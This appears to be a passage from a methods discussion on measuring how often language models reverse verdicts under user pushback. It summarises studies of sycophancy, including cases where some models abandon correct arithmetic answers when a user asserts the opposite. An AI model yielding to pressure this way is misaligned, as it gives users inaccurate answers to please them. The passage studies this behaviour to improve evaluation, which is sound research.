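An experimenter should report each class of change separately, because an overall flip rate can hide differences between models. Suppose one model reverses its verdict after 30 per cent of reorderings and never after a decisive new fact, while another reverses its verdict after 30 per cent of decisive new facts and never after a reordering. If the two kinds of change are equally common, both models have an overall flip rate of 15 per cent.

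Flip rates hide a lot even within one class. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied how eleven recent models respond when a user pushes back on an answer. They replayed a question, a committed answer and one line from the user, and asked the model to answer again. In a matched control, they deleted only the user's line. They subtracted the control's flip rate to remove flips that would have happened anyway.

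On 240 short moral stories, how often a model changed its verdict depended heavily on the kind of pushback. When the user asserted the opposite verdict fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini flipped 38 points more often than in the control, and Claude Haiku 4.5 13 points more often. When the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another, the increases were 5 and 22 points. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01), but rankings under different strengths of the same kind agreed well (0.82 and 0.88).

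The flip rate also depends on the mix of close and clear cases. Flips were almost 40 percentage points more common in stories where a model's repeated answers were divided than in stories where all 21 answers agreed. Suppose pushback flips a model's verdict in 60 per cent of close cases and 15 per cent of clear ones. The model's overall flip rate will be 19.5 per cent on a benchmark where one case in ten is close, and 37.5 per cent on a benchmark where half are.

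Some flips are improvements, but a plain flip rate counts them the same as flips from right answers to wrong ones. Huang and Zhang checked this with arithmetic problems, where they knew the right answers. When shown a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones (a gap of 51 points), mostly because it redid the calculation. Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones (a gap of 16.5 points), usually without showing any work.

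Huang and Zhang conclude that researchers who report a flip rate also need to report the kind of pushback, the answer format, the matched control, the split between close and clear cases and, where a correct answer exists, the direction of the flips. They mostly varied one setting at a time, so their figures may miss some interactions between settings.

The direction of a change is harder to score for moral verdicts. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses a benchmark's answers as the reference. On factual questions, models responded more to nudges towards the reference answer than away from it, but on moral questions they followed both at nearly the same rate. One prompting technique reduced both kinds of compliance by almost equal amounts, so it lowered the flip rate without making the models better at telling good advice from bad.

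Critics can dispute a benchmark's moral answers. An experimenter who writes down her expected responses in advance needs no answer key, because she can count the verdict flips that went the way she predicted, those that went the other way, and those where she predicted none. For changes she marked as free, she can report the verdict rate for each persona without a pass mark.

Libert and colleagues reported their four measures separately, but they also combined them into one score per scenario by taking the geometric mean. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43 for responding to decisive new information, but its near-perfect scores for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness raised its combined score to 0.81, the highest of any model in that scenario.
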